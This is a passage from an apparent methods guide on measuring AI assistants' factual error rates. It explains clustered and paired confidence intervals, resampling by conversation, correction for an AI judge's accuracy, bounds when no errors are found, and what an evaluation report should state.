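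Readers need both the uncorrected and corrected rates, but evaluators disagree about which should come first. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, uses the uncorrected rate as its main result and the corrected one as a check. This is sensible when the judge's accuracy was estimated from a small pilot, as it was there. If *J* is high and the calibration claims come from the same assistant and similar conversations, the corrected rate is the better main result.

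### Claims that are wrong together

The intervals so far treat claims as independent, but errors tend to cluster within a conversation, and this makes the real intervals wider.

Suppose people label 15 claims in each of 100 conversations and find 30% wrong. If the 1,500 claims were independent, the 95% interval would be ±1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,500), or ±2.3 percentage points.

Now suppose that claims in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means that one wrong claim says nothing about the others and 1 means that a conversation's claims are all right or all wrong. Score each wrong claim 1 and each right claim 0, and let *v* be the variance of a single score. The total for 15 independent claims has a variance of 15*v*. With the correlation, each claim also shares 0.2*v* with each of the 14 others, so the variance is

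15*v* + 15 × 14 × 0.2*v* = 15*v* × (1 + 14 × 0.2) = 15*v* × 3.8.

In general, the factor is 1 + (claims per conversation − 1) × correlation. The width of the interval is multiplied by the square root of this factor, here 1.95, so ±2.3 points becomes ±4.5. The 1,500 claims are about as informative as 395 independent ones. Labelling five claims in each of 300 conversations takes the same number of labels, but the factor is only 1.8 and the interval is ±3.1 points.

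The size of this effect varies a lot. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research proposals by language models, the same adjustment widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking unchanged.

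*Resampling by conversation* takes account of the correlation without anyone having to estimate it, and copes with conversations of different lengths.

1. Draw 100 conversations at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims from each conversation drawn, and calculate the error rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
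4. Sort the 10,000 rates and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

If the rate is corrected for the judge's errors, each round should also redraw the calibration set and recalculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.2 among the 1,500 judged claims would widen the interval around 14.3% from ±7.9 to ±9.3 points.

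Sometimes the denominator in a draw is zero, for example when the rate is the share of wrong claims that are invented and the draw has no wrong claims. *MisleadQA* (2026) treats such a result as undefined instead of zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter method that also redraws the items within each group and gives wider intervals.

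The evaluator should resample the largest unit within which errors are correlated. For Full Fact's daily repeats of the same questions, that unit is the question.

Adding more conversations doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate the safety of 141 answers. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, and their disagreements over particular answers for another 17%. In his safety and political examples, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for choices such as which judge to use. An evaluator can average several judges' results, or at least publish the rate from each judge.

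### Comparing two assistants

Suppose a second assistant answers the same user messages in the same 100 conversations and gets 25% of its claims wrong, compared with 30% for the first. With the same correlation, the two intervals are roughly 21% to 29% and 25% to 35%. The overlap between them doesn't settle whether the assistants differ.

If the evaluator treats the two results as unrelated, the difference is 5 ± 6.2 points, which could easily be chance. But a hard conversation tends to be hard for both assistants, and a *paired* comparison removes that shared difficulty. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

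√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B).

If the assistants' results have a correlation of 0.5 across conversations, the difference becomes 5 ± 4.4 points, so chance is no longer a likely explanation. The evaluator can get this interval by resampling. For each resample, the evaluator draws one set of conversations, calculates both assistants' rates on it and subtracts one rate from the other. For this reason, *MisleadQA* uses the same draws for every model. *evalci* (2026) presents free software that calculates paired and clustered intervals.

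The evaluator can also estimate in advance how many conversations a comparison needs. Under these assumptions, it would take about 160 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points, and about 440 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of three points.

If an AI judge did the labelling and was equally accurate on both assistants, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by *J*. With a *J* of 0.70, an observed difference of five points implies a true difference of about seven. Fiedler's biology example shows why the evaluator has to use human labels for each assistant to check that the judge was equally accurate on both.

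### Showing that errors are rare

If people check 1,500 claims and find none wrong, the usual formula gives an error rate of 0% ± 0 points. Resampling gives the same result, because no resample can contain an error. Neither result shows that the assistant never makes mistakes.

If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent claims is (1 − *r*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so an evaluator who finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,500 independent claims, that limit is 0.2%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces the underlying statistics to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

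This guarantee is weaker when claims come from the same conversation, because their errors may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the limit would be about 0.8%, but the correlation can't be estimated from a sample without errors. It is safer to count conversations. None of the 100 contained an error, so the report can say that fewer than 3% of conversations do.

The limit also holds only if the checker catches every error. If an AI judge catches only half of them, the limit doubles. For the coffee chain's assistant, the automatic check alone would have given an estimate that fewer than 3% of conversations had a defect.

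A clean result also does little to distinguish between very low rates. By Kaur's method, 520 independent trials would produce no failures 59% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%, and 77% of the time if it were 0.05%. A clean result therefore can't show that a developer has halved the rate.

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that the rate is below a limit, such as 5%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the share of claims that the judge would flag. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, that share is 13.5%. They then set a lower threshold for passing, to allow for chance and uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. With 1,500 judged claims and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect claims, the assistant passes only if the judge flags fewer than 8.6%. Even a flawless assistant would probably fail, because this judge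 would flag about 10% of its claims. With 1,000 correct claims in the calibration set, the threshold rises to 11.4%, and a flawless assistant would probably pass.

### What to report

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of groups they came from and the standard error. For AI judges, Fiedler adds the size and source of the calibration set, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and which kinds of chance the interval covers. Another team also needs to know the choices made before the statistics were calculated. The table below lists all of these, using the library conversation with hand-assigned labels as an example.

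| Item | What to state | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Exact version, date, settings and whether it could search | Fictional assistant, working from the pasted notice |
| Conversations | How many, and how the evaluator chose them | One, with three answers, written as an illustration |
| Reference | Which evidence counts, and which source prevails | The notice only; earlier turns only show what a reply means |
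| Splitting | Instructions, worked examples and model | By hand; separate facts and presuppositions listed, opinions and advice left out |
| Repeats | Whether they count | Each claim counts once; two wrong claims, the cost and the wing, appear twice |
| Labels | Definitions and rules for hard cases | Distorted if the notice can correct the claim, invented if it can't; a hedged guess is unverifiable |
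| Labellers | People or judge, instructions and agreement | One person, so no agreement figure |
| Counts | The number of claims with each label | 3 correct, 2 distorted, 2 invented, 1 unverifiable |
| Rate | The total, and the result with other reasonable totals | 4 of 8 checkable claims (50%); 4 of 7 without the unverifiable one (57%); 3 of 3 answers |
| Correction | Raw and corrected rates, method, calibration set, sensitivity and specificity | None, because no AI judge took part |
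| Interval | Method, and the unit resampled | None, because one conversation can't show how much conversations vary |
| Files | Answers, claims, labels and code | The notice, the three answers and the labelled claims |

A one-sentence version for the library would be: "In one conversation checked by hand against the notice, four of the eight checkable claims were wrong (two distorted and two invented), and a ninth claim could not be verified."
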